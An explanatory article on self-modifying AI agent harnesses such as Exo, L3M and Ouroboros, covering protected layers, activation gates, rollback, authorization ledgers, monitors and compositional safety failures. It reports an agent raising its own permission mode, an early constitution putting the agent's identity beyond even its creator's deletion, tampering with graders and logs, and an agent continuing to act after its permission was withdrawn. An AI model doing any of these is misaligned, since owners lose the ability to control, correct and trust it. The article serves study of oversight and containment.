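The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor test each version on a benchmark before using it as a parent. Many agent owners have no suitable benchmark, and their agents may work on a single job for days. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets an agent edit its harness during a job and continue with the new version.

A faulty edit can disable the agent along with the code it would need to repair itself. It can also erase the agent's memory, its work or the record of what went wrong. Exo addresses both dangers by dividing the harness into two layers.

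The protected layer contains:

- the history of messages, tool calls, results and harness replacements, with the cost of each model call
- a store for memory and other files, which keeps their earlier versions
- the credentials for outside services
- the interface to the sandbox
- the guardian, an activation gate for new versions of the harness

The agent can edit nearly everything else, including its tools, its prompts, how it selects and shortens the material it sends to the model, how it searches its memory, and how it decides when to attempt another improvement. The design borrows from exokernels, 1990s operating systems that protected as little as possible and left the rest to ordinary programs.

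Krentsel and colleagues describe the agent at step *t* as a state with three components:

*sₜ* = (*dₜ*, *eₜ*, π*ₜ*)

Here *dₜ* is the stored data, including the history, *eₜ* is the content of the sandbox, and π*ₜ* is the version of the harness now running. The agent chooses an operation *aₜ*, and a protected mechanism *K* carries it out:

*sₜ₊₁* = *K*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)

The agent can thus request any operation, but the result depends on rules that it cannot edit. One of these rules concerns the history *H*:

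*H*(*dₜ*) ≼ *H*(*dₜ₊₁*)

The symbol ≼ means "is the beginning of". The old history must be the beginning of the new one, so the agent can add records but cannot change or delete any.

The other rule concerns replacement. If the agent proposes a new version π′, the guardian *G* examines it and returns 1 or 0:

π*ₜ₊₁* = π′ if *G*(*sₜ*, π′) = 1, and π*ₜ₊₁* = π*ₜ* otherwise

A candidate version replaces the current one if it gets a 1, and the current version keeps running if the candidate gets a 0. The agent writes the candidate but cannot activate it without the guardian.

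### One edit, step by step

In one experiment, an agent played an online game based on *RuneScape* and had to train its character's fighting skills. It wrote a tool that combined many fighting moves into one call. The tool kept failing to attack certain targets, so the agent revised it to skip them and retreat earlier. Suppose the first draft of this revision was missing a bracket.

The agent edits the tool's source file, which Exo makes available inside the sandbox. This changes *e* but not π, so the old tool stays in use. The agent then asks to replace it. The guardian tries to build the new version, fails because of the missing bracket, and returns 0. The harness π stays unchanged, and Exo adds the request and the refusal to the history.

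The agent corrects the bracket and asks again. This time the build succeeds, *G* returns 1, and π′ becomes the running harness. The history still contains the failed attempt, and the sandbox is unchanged, so the character continues the same task with the revised tool.

If the new tool performed badly, the agent could return to the earlier code, which would have to pass the guardian's checks like any other version. The history would still record the failed tool, so the agent would have evidence against trying it again and the owner could find out what had happened.

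An append-only history keeps records as the system wrote them, whether or not they were accurate. The agent can edit Exo's tools, so if it introduces an error into a tool that counts deleted files, the history may preserve the wrong count forever.

### What the proof covers

Krentsel and colleagues prove that no sequence of edits by the agent can damage the history or the earlier versions of stored files. The proof works one step at a time, like the argument for Schneider's security automaton. The protected data start out intact, and *K* performs only operations that preserve them.

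The proof covers the system's design. It assumes that every operation on protected data passes through *K* and that *K*'s code correctly follows its rules. Krentsel and colleagues state that direct access to the storage, or an administrator's unrestricted power to delete, would break the first assumption. They also state that Exo's development configuration, in which much of the system is writable, does not enforce the restrictions. The proof's guarantee therefore does not apply to that configuration.

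A similar argument applies to the guardian. Let *C* be some property of a harness. If the first version has *C*, and *G* returns 1 only for versions that have it, then every version has *C* when the guardian installs it. This result holds for activation gates in general, and its usefulness depends entirely on the choice of *C*.

Exo's default guardian checks only that the new version builds. It would reject a version with a missing bracket, but it would accept one with a tool that pays an invoice twice after a slow reply. It would also accept a version in which the agent had removed the prompt's instruction to ask before deleting files. The sandbox, network rules and protected credentials would have to limit the damage, as they would for an agent that had never edited itself.

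A successful build also does not mean that the new version will keep running. If it hangs, something outside it must have the authority to stop it and start an older one. Krentsel and colleagues note that preserving the data does not guarantee that anything has this authority.

They discuss stricter guardians but did not test any. A guardian could ask a language model to inspect the code, could try the new version in a copy of the environment, or could show a person the change and the reasons for it. The agent could propose extra tests, but someone else would have to approve any change to the conditions for acceptance. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) takes another approach, admitting new behavioural rules only after replaying old work or running trials on new work.

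The amount of protected code matters too. Exo's core runtime, including the protected mechanisms, has about 20,000 lines, while the editable harness starts at about 1,000. Krentsel and colleagues call the protected layer minimal, and it does prescribe very little about how the agent works. But Anderson asked for a mechanism small enough to analyse and test completely, and 20,000 lines is a lot to analyse, even without the operating system and the sandbox underneath. Krentsel and colleagues do not say how many of those lines the guarantees depend on. If only a small share matters for the guarantees, separating that code from the rest would make Exo much easier to trust.

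### What Exo's experiments measured

Krentsel and colleagues compared Exo with an agent that started with the same harness but could not edit it. Both agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and received the same feedback on a series of practice tasks. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications such as payment services, the agents practised on 50 tasks and then worked on 100 variants without feedback. On SREGym, which introduces faults into running computer services, they practised on 21 incidents and then diagnosed 20 new ones. Continual Learning Bench consisted of 19 programming problems in a fixed order, with no separate test phase.

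| Benchmark | Measure | Without self-editing | With self-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Tasks passed | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| | Model cost per task | $0.359 | $0.141 |
| SREGym | Median diagnosis time | 81 seconds | 53 seconds |
| | Model cost per incident | $0.892 | $0.584 |
| Continual Learning Bench | Problems solved | 100% | 100% |
| | Model cost per problem | $0.507 | $0.436 |

On AppWorld, self-editing cut the cost of the test tasks by 61 percent without changing the pass rate. The saving was 43 percent when the cost of the practice phase was included. Much of the saving came from simple changes. For example, the agent wrote a tool that fetched instructions for several applications at once. It also moved a changing task list out of its standing prompt so that the model provider could reuse more of its earlier processing.

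The benefit depends on the task and the model. In the fighting task, Exo cost $3.71, compared with $7.26 for Codex and $7.95 for the Pi harness, although each figure comes from a single run. In the task of completing as many different quests as possible, Exo was the most expensive of the three, because tools built for one quest were of little use in the next. With the weaker GPT-5-mini on AppWorld, self-editing brought no clear gain. The agent made few edits and did not reuse the tools it had built, and it passed 59 percent of the tasks for $6.63, compared with 55 percent for $6.73 without self-editing.

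These efficiency results are good, but they are not evidence of containment, because no experiment tested whether the guardian or the protected storage would withstand an agent that was trying to do something other than its job. Exo has also handled roughly 10,000 tasks in production, which suggests that the design is practical, but ordinary use is a weak test of a security boundary.

However, the edits came early, which is useful to an owner. In the AppWorld run that the paper follows in detail, the agent revised its harness after each of the first three tasks, and its total cost fell below the other agent's by the ninth. In the fighting task, it made 16 edits in the first run and none when it repeated the task with a new character. The repeat run cost only $1.92. An owner could allow edits during a practice period, have someone review the final version, and then block further edits. For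 repetitive work, this would probably keep most of the savings and require one careful review instead of dozens of hasty ones.

### A stricter gate for new tools

Exo lets an agent edit almost the whole harness and checks very little about the result. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its agents can add tools and adjust some of their own instructions, but a new tool has to pass checks that prevent it from giving the agent new powers.

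L3M uses Lean both as its programming language and as its proof checker. When an agent starts, the harness creates a set of tokens from the permissions the owner granted. Each token represents one kind of access and specifies its limits, such as which folders the agent may read or which websites it may contact. Every operation on files, the network or other programs requires the matching token, and only the harness can create one.

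Suppose an agent often has to list the unfinished items in a project's files. It can write a small Lean program to do this and save it in its own folder. The next time the agent starts, the harness offers the program as a tool if it passes three checks:

- **Seal.** The program must be a single expression made from approved components, with nothing that could create a token or contact the operating system directly. The harness checks the program's form before Lean processes it, because processing Lean source can itself run code.
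- **Type.** The program must declare the kinds of access it uses, and Lean rejects it if it uses any others. This one declares only reading files, so it would fail if it also tried to fetch a web page.
- **Surface.** The declared access must be of a kind that L3M allows for such programs, and the agent must already hold the tokens for it.

None of these checks tests whether the program lists the right items. Whether a tool is safe is undecidable, so the checks test whether it can reach anything the agent could not reach before, which is a conservative substitute of the kind Hamlen and colleagues describe. A faulty or malicious tool can still do whatever the agent's permissions allow. If the owner has granted access to both private files and the whole internet, L3M will not reject a tool for using both.

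The proofs cover individual checks. For example, one theorem states that an accepted program directly names only approved components. But no theorem covers the whole loading process, and Eisenach and colleagues say there is no proof that malicious Lean source cannot affect the computer while the harness loads it. They also rely on the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, several standard programs and six small C files.

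Limiting an agent to safe tools reduced how much work it could do. Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on work at a computer's command line:

| Harness and tools | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command line | 41.7% |
| L3M with only reversible or bounded tools | 27.0% |
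| The same, without self-written tools | 24.3% |

The drop from 41.7 to 27.0 percent is the fairest measure of the restriction, because the harness is the same in both cases. The gap between L3M and Claude Code exists partly because nobody had tuned L3M for performance. Self-written tools raised the score by less than three percentage points, or one task out of 37. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how useful this kind of self-extension is, and the prompt did not encourage the agent to write tools.

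L3M's own source code is also a Lean program that an agent could edit. Proofs offer less protection here than they seem to, because the agent could weaken a theorem and the code would still build, although an edit that broke the theorem would not. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent must control the theorems and the evaluation. The permission file in the "project" folder had the same weakness.

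### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback makes a weak gate more tolerable, because the owner can reverse a bad edit that the gate accepted. Exo can restore the harness code, the stored data and the sandbox separately, so an owner can remove a faulty tool without losing the work the agent did with it, or recover damaged files without losing useful improvements to the harness.

When Exo uses Docker, a common system for running programs in isolation, its snapshots leave out the memory of running processes and any source code stored on the host computer. L3M saves a file's contents before each change so that it can restore the file when someone rewinds the agent to an earlier turn. Neither system can take back a message or payment that has already been sent.

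If rolling back an agent's code also restored its old spending record, the agent could spend the same money again. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore separates an agent's authority from its code. In this design, a ledger outside the agent gives every activated version a new generation number, even if its code is identical to an earlier version's. Suppose an agent has spent 80 of its 100 dollars when its owner restores last week's code. The restored agent counts as a new generation, with 20 dollars left to spend and without any permissions the owner has withdrawn since last week.

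Copying creates a related problem. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that may spend 100 units and occupy one place in a production system. It produces two successors, and a gate checks each one separately. Each stays within the original limits, so the gate approves it with the original permissions. Each approval is correct on its own, but together the successors can now spend 200 units and occupy two places.

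Their ledger prevents this by dividing what remains of the parent's budget among its successors. It retires the parent and activates the successors in a single operation, so a crash halfway through cannot leave both generations active. If the owner revokes a permission, every descendant that depends on it loses it, including any that were offline at the time. This would matter for Exo, because Krentsel and colleagues propose letting agents split into parallel lines that try out different edits.

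Zhu and Wang prove these properties on the assumption that every protected action passes through the ledger's checks. Their prototype made the right decision in all 32 test cases. It also did so when they connected it to a real code change from the Darwin Gödel Machine. That change affected only the agent's editing tool, so the test shows that the ledger can work with existing software, but not how it would handle a long series of edits. The prototype also does not verify who sends its requests, as a real deployment would have to.

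### Who decides on activation

These systems protect different things for different reasons. The Darwin Gödel Machine's outer program is fixed mainly to save computing power, Exo protects an agent from its own mistakes, and L3M is designed for cases where an attacker may be choosing the agent's actions. Only L3M's gate checks what a change would allow the agent to reach.

| System | What stays fixed | What the agent can edit | Who or what activates a change |
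|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theoretical) | Hardware, including the clock and inputs | All software, including the proof searcher and utility function | The machine itself, after finding a proof |
| Gödel Agent | The language model | All of its own code, including its improvement routine | The agent |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Model, tests, archive, choice of parents, proposal routine, sandbox and time limits | Its tools, prompts and working methods | The outer program, if the new version runs and can still edit code |
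| Hyperagents | Model, tests and, in the main experiments, choice of parents | Its task code and its procedure for proposing improvements | The outer program, after evaluation |
| Exo | History, earlier versions of stored files, credentials, sandbox interface and guardian | Its tools, prompts, memory handling and improvement strategy | The guardian, by default if the new version builds |
| L3M | Permissions, budgets, history and the checks on new tools | Its own tools, its automatic responses to events and its copy of shared instructions | The harness for new tools; a person for changes to the shared instructions |

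## When permitted changes add up to an unsafe agent

An activation gate normally judges one change at a time. An owner who approves fifty changes this way may never have tested the agent with all fifty in place. Experiments from the autumn of 2026 show that changes can pass a careful check individually but make the agent unsafe in combination. They also show that an unchanged agent can become unsafe when the rules around it change.

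### Two harmless updates

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied updates to three parts of a harness: memory, instructions and skills, and tools. A compositional safety failure occurs when updates to different parts are safe separately but unsafe together.

In their example, members of an authorized group may access any account on a certain list. One update adds Bob to the group, which is defined in the agent's instructions. Another adds an account to the list, which is stored in the agent's memory. Either update alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to the account, even though neither update mentions both Bob and the account.

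The researchers tested whether such failures occur in practice by combining four published self-improvement methods, for memory, prompts, skills and tools, in one harness. The agent used Qwen3-32B, and nobody tried to attack it. Each test case had a request and two updates. They ran the request with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. A case qualified only if the agent was safe in the first three runs and still did its job with each update alone.

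Of the 1,411 qualifying cases, 43 became unsafe with both updates. The rate was 14.0 percent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, 18.2 percent on Agent-SafetyBench and 1.5 percent on Agent Security Bench. Another 18 failures required three updates, 15 of them among 138 qualifying cases on AgentDojo. In these failures, each update was safe alone and so was every pair, so an owner who had tested all the pairs would have missed them.

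The study is good evidence that these failures can arise without an attacker, but weak evidence of how often they occur in deployed agents, and the paper does not present its rates as estimates of that frequency. All the AgentDojo cases used variants of one refund calculation and the same new tool, so the 22 failures there may have only a few distinct causes. The 18.2 percent figure is 2 cases out of 11. On Agent Security Bench, the researchers chose in advance a powerful tool for each agent that its tasks did not call for.

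Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If each of the three parts has *n* items, the number of combinations that draw on at least two parts is 3*n*² + *n*³. With ten items in each part, there are 1,300 combinations, and adding one item to any part creates another 120. A combination may also stay inactive during the tests and first take effect months later, when a request brings its items together.

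Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that keeps a map of possible interactions between items in the harness. Each item is a point on the map, and a link can join two or more points. When the agent adds an item, the monitor searches nearby links for combinations that might matter, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which items are affecting the current decision. If all the items in a link are active, the monitor checks the proposed action before the action takes effect.

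The table compares this monitor with three alternatives. SHE retests the whole harness after an update, and HarnessLens retests only changes that seem relevant to behaviour.

| Benchmark | Qualifying cases | Failures with no monitor | With SHE | With HarnessLens | Checking every action | New monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
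| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The new monitor checked 20 to 34 percent of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. Agents completed about as many tasks with it as with the alternatives, or slightly more. However, the check used each benchmark's own definition of a violation, and most owners don't have such an exact definition. The monitor also relies on a language model to decide which combinations to watch, and it never checks a combination missing from the map.

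The example with Bob has a simpler solution. His access depends on two lists that the agent can edit. If the fixed layer held both lists, it would refuse his request regardless of the agent's instructions and memory. A monitor that enforces a safety property on outward actions also works the same way regardless of what led to those actions. So compositional failures are mainly a problem for activation gates and for rules that rely on information the agent can change.

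Permissions in the fixed layer can also be unsafe in combination. Zhu and Wang consider two successors of one agent, one of which may read sensitive data while the other may contact outside addresses. Working together, they can send the data out. Zhu and Wang's ledger therefore checks the complete action, including the data and the destination, against a single authorization. Cooperating successors do not acquire each other's permissions.

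### Rules that the agent writes for itself

The system in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* tests proposed changes much more thoroughly than Exo's default guardian does. Its agent learns by writing rules in ordinary language, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action", while the model's weights stay fixed.

An evaluation service scores the agent's work after every turn on measures such as task progress and correct tool use. If the scores stall or fall, the harness posts a notice in a workspace outside the conversation. The agent can read the notice, study the record of what went wrong and propose a rule. It has no tool for editing the evaluator, the gate, the stored cases or the record of approvals.

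The gate prefers to test a rule by replay. It reruns up to three past sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two sessions in which at least some scores were good, this time with the new rule in force. Scores run from 0 to 1. Let Δ*ⱼ*(*s*) be the change in score *j* on session *s*, and let *t* be the score that the rule is meant to improve. The gate admits the rule if

Δ*ₜ*(*s*) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed session, and

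Δ*ⱼ*(*s*) > −0.05 for every score and every replayed session.

A single loss of 0.05 or more therefore outweighs any improvement. If replay is impossible, the gate tries the rule in three new sessions and admits it if the failure stops or becomes rare enough. This forward trial does not test for side effects, and a bad rule can do damage during it.

The researchers compared agents with and without this harness in 16 pairs of runs, using four models on AppWorld, Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate admitted 1,244 of them. Of the 383 rules rejected because of replay, 172 had not fixed the original problem, and 211 had fixed it but made something else worse. Those 211 were about a quarter of the rules decided by replay, and a gate that checked only whether a rule solved its problem would have admitted them all.

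The forward trials were much less selective. Replay was not possible on Terminal-Bench because each test would have required rebuilding the task's environment, so the gate relied on forward trials there. It rejected nothing in four runs. Gate approval therefore meant something quite different on Terminal-Bench than on AppWorld, where replay supplied most of the evidence.

Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. In the largest comparison, 166 AppWorld tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The harness raised total spending by 72 percent and made runs take between 1.7 and 7 times as long. The researchers did not run a version that admitted the agent's rules without testing them, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the gate.

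Rules that passed the gate may also have done harm as they accumulated. In an AppWorld run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last. Over the same period, the agent's score went from 0.017 above the ordinary agent's to 0.016 below it. The rules may have given conflicting advice, or there may have been too many for the model to use well. This was the clearest decline among five runs with such data, three of which improved over time, so chance may explain part of it.

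The harness has a second check for this problem, which replays the stored cases with all the active rules together, but it did not prevent the decline. The check replays only sessions stored after a diagnosed failure and looks for a loss of at least 0.05 on one of them. The decline was smaller and spread across many tasks. Replaying an old session may also fail to reproduce the rules that the agent would look up in live work.

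Replay also cannot reveal harm in a situation that no stored session contains, and the gate samples at most two sessions for side effects. It can detect only what the scores measure, which in these experiments was success at tasks. A rule that made an agent faster by having it copy customer files into a shared folder would pass if no score covered privacy. A replayed session cannot show how a customer would have reacted to a different email. The researchers also assume that the agent is not trying to manipulate the evaluator.

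A model may ignore even a good written rule. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) let an optimizer write instructions for a programming agent. The first instruction told the agent not to finish with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project, the number of times it did so rose from three to six. When the optimizer instead changed the harness code to block such changes, the number fell to zero. The sample is small, but the result supports moving a rule into code whenever code can check it.

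Shah and Kathrotia also cite research showing that a few poisoned training tasks can teach a self-modifying agent lasting insecure habits while the fixed layer stays intact.

### Small losses and reused tests

A gate that tolerates small losses can admit a large one in stages. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, express this as a bound. If the gate allows change *u* to increase the error rate on an old kind of task by at most ε*ᵤ*, then after *k* changes the total increase can be as large as

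ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*ₖ*.

If each change may lower a score by up to 0.04 from the previous version, twenty changes could take it from 0.9 to 0.1 and still pass every check. The Self-Healing Harness avoids this on the sessions it replays by comparing each result with the score it recorded when it stored the session, so repeated small losses eventually exceed the limit.

Wei and colleagues also derive a gate that would rarely admit a harmful change by chance. Let Δ be the true change in the agent's average error rate on earlier kinds of task, and let Δ̂ be the change measured on *m* new tasks. If the gate considers at most *K* candidates in each of *T* rounds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

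Δ ≤ Δ̂ + √(2 ln(*KT*/δ)/*m*).

The gate admits a candidate only if the right-hand side is below zero, meaning the measured improvement must exceed the margin of error.

This kind of assurance requires a lot of testing. To limit the chance of any mistake to 5 percent over 100 rounds, with one candidate per round, the gate would need more than 6,000 tasks per round to accept a measured improvement of five percentage points. With five tasks per round, the required improvement would be 174 percentage points. An error rate can't fall by more than 100 points, so the gate would reject every candidate.

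The tasks also have to be new in every round. If the gate reuses them, its earlier verdicts influence what the agent proposes next, and the agent can gradually adapt to the test. Wei and colleagues point out that some existing systems reuse their validation tasks, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Even with new tasks, the guarantee covers only average performance, so an agent could pass after becoming much better at routine invoices but worse at detecting fraud.

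For most owners, this is a reason to use statistical gates only for performance. Testing an agent on a few thousand tasks is a laborious way to show that it rarely sends out private files. A network rule that stops it from sending them takes less work and does not need new evidence after every edit.

### When the owner changes the rules

An approved change can become unsafe later even if the agent makes no further changes. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks its permission before every protected action. To save money, it rewrites itself to reuse the answer until its own access token changes. The rewritten agent passes all the tests. The service then introduces delegated permissions, which somebody else can withdraw without changing the agent's token. The rewritten agent continues to act after losing permission,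 while the original would have stopped.

The researchers had three models repeatedly optimize programs for tasks of this kind, then introduced a new permission rule that no earlier test had covered. Under the new rule, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized became unsafe, while every original program remained correct.

The researchers then tested a system that keeps an archive of earlier versions, using the Darwin Gödel Machine's published code for scoring and selection. With the old test scores still in the archive, the system went on selecting an unsafe program in 22 of 48 histories. Each of those 22 archives contained a correct program, but the old scores ranked it lower. When the researchers reran the tests under the new rule and updated the scores, the system selected no unsafe programs. On a separate set of tests with combinations of events that the retesting hadn't covered,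 the selected program was still unsafe in 3 of the 48 histories, compared with 25 under the old scores.

Safety also depends on which version the owner retests. In a related experiment with 72 histories, retesting only the version that the model would edit next left 22 unsafe programs in use. Retesting the version that would run left no programs that were unsafe on the main tests and two that were unsafe on the separate tests.

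A failed test protects people only if it changes what runs. Many gates, including Exo's guardian, respond to a rejected update by keeping the current version, which is sensible if that version is safe. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared two responses in 14 cases where the current program and both proposed replacements had failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, and returning to the original program made all 14 safe. The fallback must also pass the current tests, and if no version does, the fixed layer should pause the agent.

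Returning to the original can also help with repairs. In one experiment, models tried to repair 42 failed programs they had produced, over six rounds. At the end, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the failed program, compared with only one when they started from the original program. The advantage was smaller for some models, and stronger models repaired most of the programs either way.

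These precautions still allowed useful changes. The final programs were all correct and cut the cost of running the service by more than 43 percent on average, either with full testing throughout or with a return to a tested earlier version after a failure. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed the savings for a program that runs only briefly. The tasks were also small simulations, and the researchers supplied a correct statement of the new rule, whereas an owner may not learn that a supplier has changed how permissions work until something goes wrong.

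### Boundary rules in the 2026 surveys

Surveys and framework papers from 2026 recommend similar boundaries for self-modifying agents. Four rules recur, in varying words:

- The agent cannot alter its grader or its logs.
- An edit to the agent cannot give it new privileges.
- The owner treats stored memory, learned rules and self-written tools as untrusted.
- The owner retests the agent, including archived versions, when the safety rules change.

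The rule about retesting has the most direct experimental support, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the same archives using old and new scores. Shah and Kathrotia base their version of the rule on that work.

There is also empirical evidence for protecting graders and logs. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used a language model to audit published runs of five systems and found signs of tampering in all five. Keeping graders and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox is ordinary engineering, and it deterministically blocks direct changes to them. However, Wei and colleagues note that an agent can still learn to satisfy a flawed test without doing what the owner wanted.

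The ban on new privileges rests more on argument. Wei and colleagues write that creating a capability must not confer authority, and Shah and Kathrotia would never let a modified harness have broader access to files, networks or other programs than its parent. Zhu and Wang's ledger is one way to enforce such a limit. None of this work measures how much harm the rule prevents in practice. The case for it is still strong, because without it an agent could remove any other limit by editing itself.

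The danger from an agent's memory is documented, but the remedy of treating that memory as untrusted is mostly a matter of judgement. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and concluded that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely or gives it more authority. For example, an agent might correctly note that a manager approved one refund by telephone, and later turn the note into a general rule that telephone approval is enough. The new rule may save time, but Chen and colleagues stress that usefulness does not give an agent permission.

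An owner can record where each memory came from and limit what it may influence. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that tracking origins mainly helps detect problems, so the fixed layer still has to restrict what the agent can do with a bad memory. In the refund example, the layer could require a manager's approval through a separate system, regardless of what the agent has concluded about telephone calls.

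Deleting a bad memory may not be enough to remove its effects. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that unsafe effects can persist in whatever the agent derived from the original experience. If the agent has already turned the note about the refund into a rule and built a tool on that rule, the owner has to find and correct the note, the rule and the tool. Chen and colleagues found little research on how to repair what an agent has derived from a bad memory, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

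## A 161-day deployment of an agent that rewrites its own code

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes Hope, an agent that dealt with about 3,600 people over 161 days while rewriting its own program. Most of the evidence about self-modifying agents comes from benchmarks, where a run lasts hours or days and nobody depends on the result. Hope runs on Ouroboros, an open-source harness that can change its own prompts, tools and core code. Hope started in February 2026 and communicates through seven channels, including web chat, voice calls and email.

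Hope makes some edits to fix faults found during ordinary work. For example, after people noticed that it occasionally sent the same message twice, it traced the cause and added a check for duplicates. At other times, its task is to improve its own program, and finishing one change can schedule the next. Users can suggest changes, but the agent decides which ones to pursue. The normal process for a self-edit doesn't include human approval.

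### What the agent can edit

A launcher and a supervisor sit outside the part of Ouroboros that the agent normally edits. They start the program, manage its processes and handle emergency stops. The rest is in a repository, a folder of code under version control, which contains the agent's main loop, tools, prompts, memory handling and user interface. The repository also contains the code that organizes the review of self-edits, so the agent can edit part of the activation gate meant to check its changes.

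The owner chooses one of three modes to limit what the agent can change:

- **Light** blocks all edits to the repository.
- **Advanced** permits ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent.
- **Pro** permits edits to the protected files too, if they pass review.

The April 2026 release notes for the desktop edition of Joi Lab's *Ouroboros* list the agent's written constitution, its safety code, the build scripts and the supervisor's version-control code among the protected files. In pro mode, this part of the fixed layer stayed fixed only as long as the reviewers rejected changes to it. The notes also record that an agent raised its own mode while working on a video task, and that the developers then locked the setting at start-up. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not say which mode Hope used.

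### The path of a self-edit

To change its own program, the agent has to commit the change, which means adding it to the repository's permanent history. The process has five steps:

1. Ordinary code runs preliminary checks on the version number, the boundaries between code and data, and the size of the program.
2. The code computes a fingerprint of the proposed change, a value that serves to detect any later alteration.
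3. A panel of language models reviews the change against the constitution.
4. The code computes the fingerprint again and aborts the commit if it has changed.
5. If the fingerprints match and the panel has approved, the commit goes through and later tasks run on the new code.

Suppose the panel approves a 20-line repair, and another process adds a line to it before the commit. The second fingerprint causes the commit to fail, and the agent has to submit the longer version for a new review. Otherwise, the extra line would enter the program without approval.

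The owner can also have another model review the change against the whole repository, considering the agent's goals and how parts of the code depend on one another. This step is the most likely to detect that a harmless-looking edit is unsafe in combination with an earlier one, but it runs only in the max setting, not in low. Even so, the panel alone is much more demanding than Exo's default gate, which checks only that a new version builds.

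### Where fixed code ends

Ouroboros combines deterministic controls with controls that rely on a model's judgement:

| Control | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Write guards | Fixed code | Block ordinary writes to governance files |
| Fingerprints | Fixed code | Tie the panel's verdict to one exact change |
| Spending limit | Fixed code | Caps spending at a level that the agent's ordinary tools cannot raise |
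| Public tool whitelist | Fixed code | Stops public messages from directly triggering commits, restarts, terminal commands or identity edits |
| Stop command | Fixed code | Ends all the agent's processes |
| Review panel | Model judgement | Decides whether a change is sound and fits the constitution |
| Whole-repository review | Model judgement | Looks for wider effects, in the max setting only |

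Fixed code can verify that enough reviewers voted on a particular change, but not that the change is safe. If the panel approves an edit that makes later reviews more lenient, the fingerprint checks will enforce the lenient reviews as reliably as the strict ones. Similarly, the public whitelist prevents members of the public from ordering a commit, but their suggestions can still lead to one if the agent adopts one and the reviewers accept the code.

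The constitution is a set of numbered principles, many of them too vague for deterministic code to check. One, for example, is that the agent should ground its claims in evidence. Another is that decisions should go through the model and hard-coded behaviour should be minimal, which is odd because the system's firmest protections are hard-coded.

The text has also changed a good deal. According to Anton Razzhigaev's original *Ouroboros* repository (2026), an early version said that no command, even the creator's, could delete the agent's identity core. A reviewer following that version would have had grounds to reject an edit that gave the owner this power. The August version gives precedence to the operator's authority to shut down, roll back or replace the agent. The stop command existed under both versions and did not depend on either.

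The spending limit has at times relied on an incorrect total. According to the original repository's change log, the budget tracker at first omitted the agent's spending on background thinking, and another error counted some spending twice. Later releases corrected both errors.

### How good the reviewers are

Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models can share blind spots with the agent. The risk depends partly on which models are on the panel. In the April desktop edition, if an owner had access to models from only OpenAI or only Anthropic, the default panel filled its three reviewer slots with two models, one of which was the agent's own main model.

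*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured a 52.2 percent overlap between the findings of two reviews when the same model did both, and between 37 and 46 percent when different models did. Using three models from different developers is therefore worthwhile, but their reviews are still not independent.

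Reviewers can also miss many errors. *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025), a study from IBM Research, tested four models already in use as judges on 100 programs in COBOL, an old business language. Alone, they detected about 45 to 63 percent of the errors. When a separate analytic checker supplied hints, the best judge reached 74 percent. These rates may not apply to Hope's code, which is very different from COBOL, but the result is a good reason to run more deterministic checks before the panel and show it the findings.

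One of Hope's repairs changed what a reviewer reads. Ouroboros can run a deep review of its whole program, separately from the review of each commit. These deep reviews kept failing because the material was too long for the model, so the agent replaced the code that assembled the material. The new version ranks files by how central they are to the program and keeps the total within the model's limit. The repair was sensible, but it means the agent wrote the rule for which of its own files get the most scrutiny, and a file with few connections to the rest of the program can still do harm.

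### The record to 6 August 2026

By 6 August, Hope had made 1,085 self-modification commits, and the panel had reviewed 1,522 attempted self-edits. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that the agent wrote 94.2 percent of commits. They also report a "recent" block rate of 63.5 percent but don't give the period it covers. The rate may not apply to all 1,522 attempts, so multiplying the two would not reliably give the number of rejected edits. Commits that restore an earlier reviewed version are exempt from review, so the commit total can include changes that were not among the reviewed attempts.

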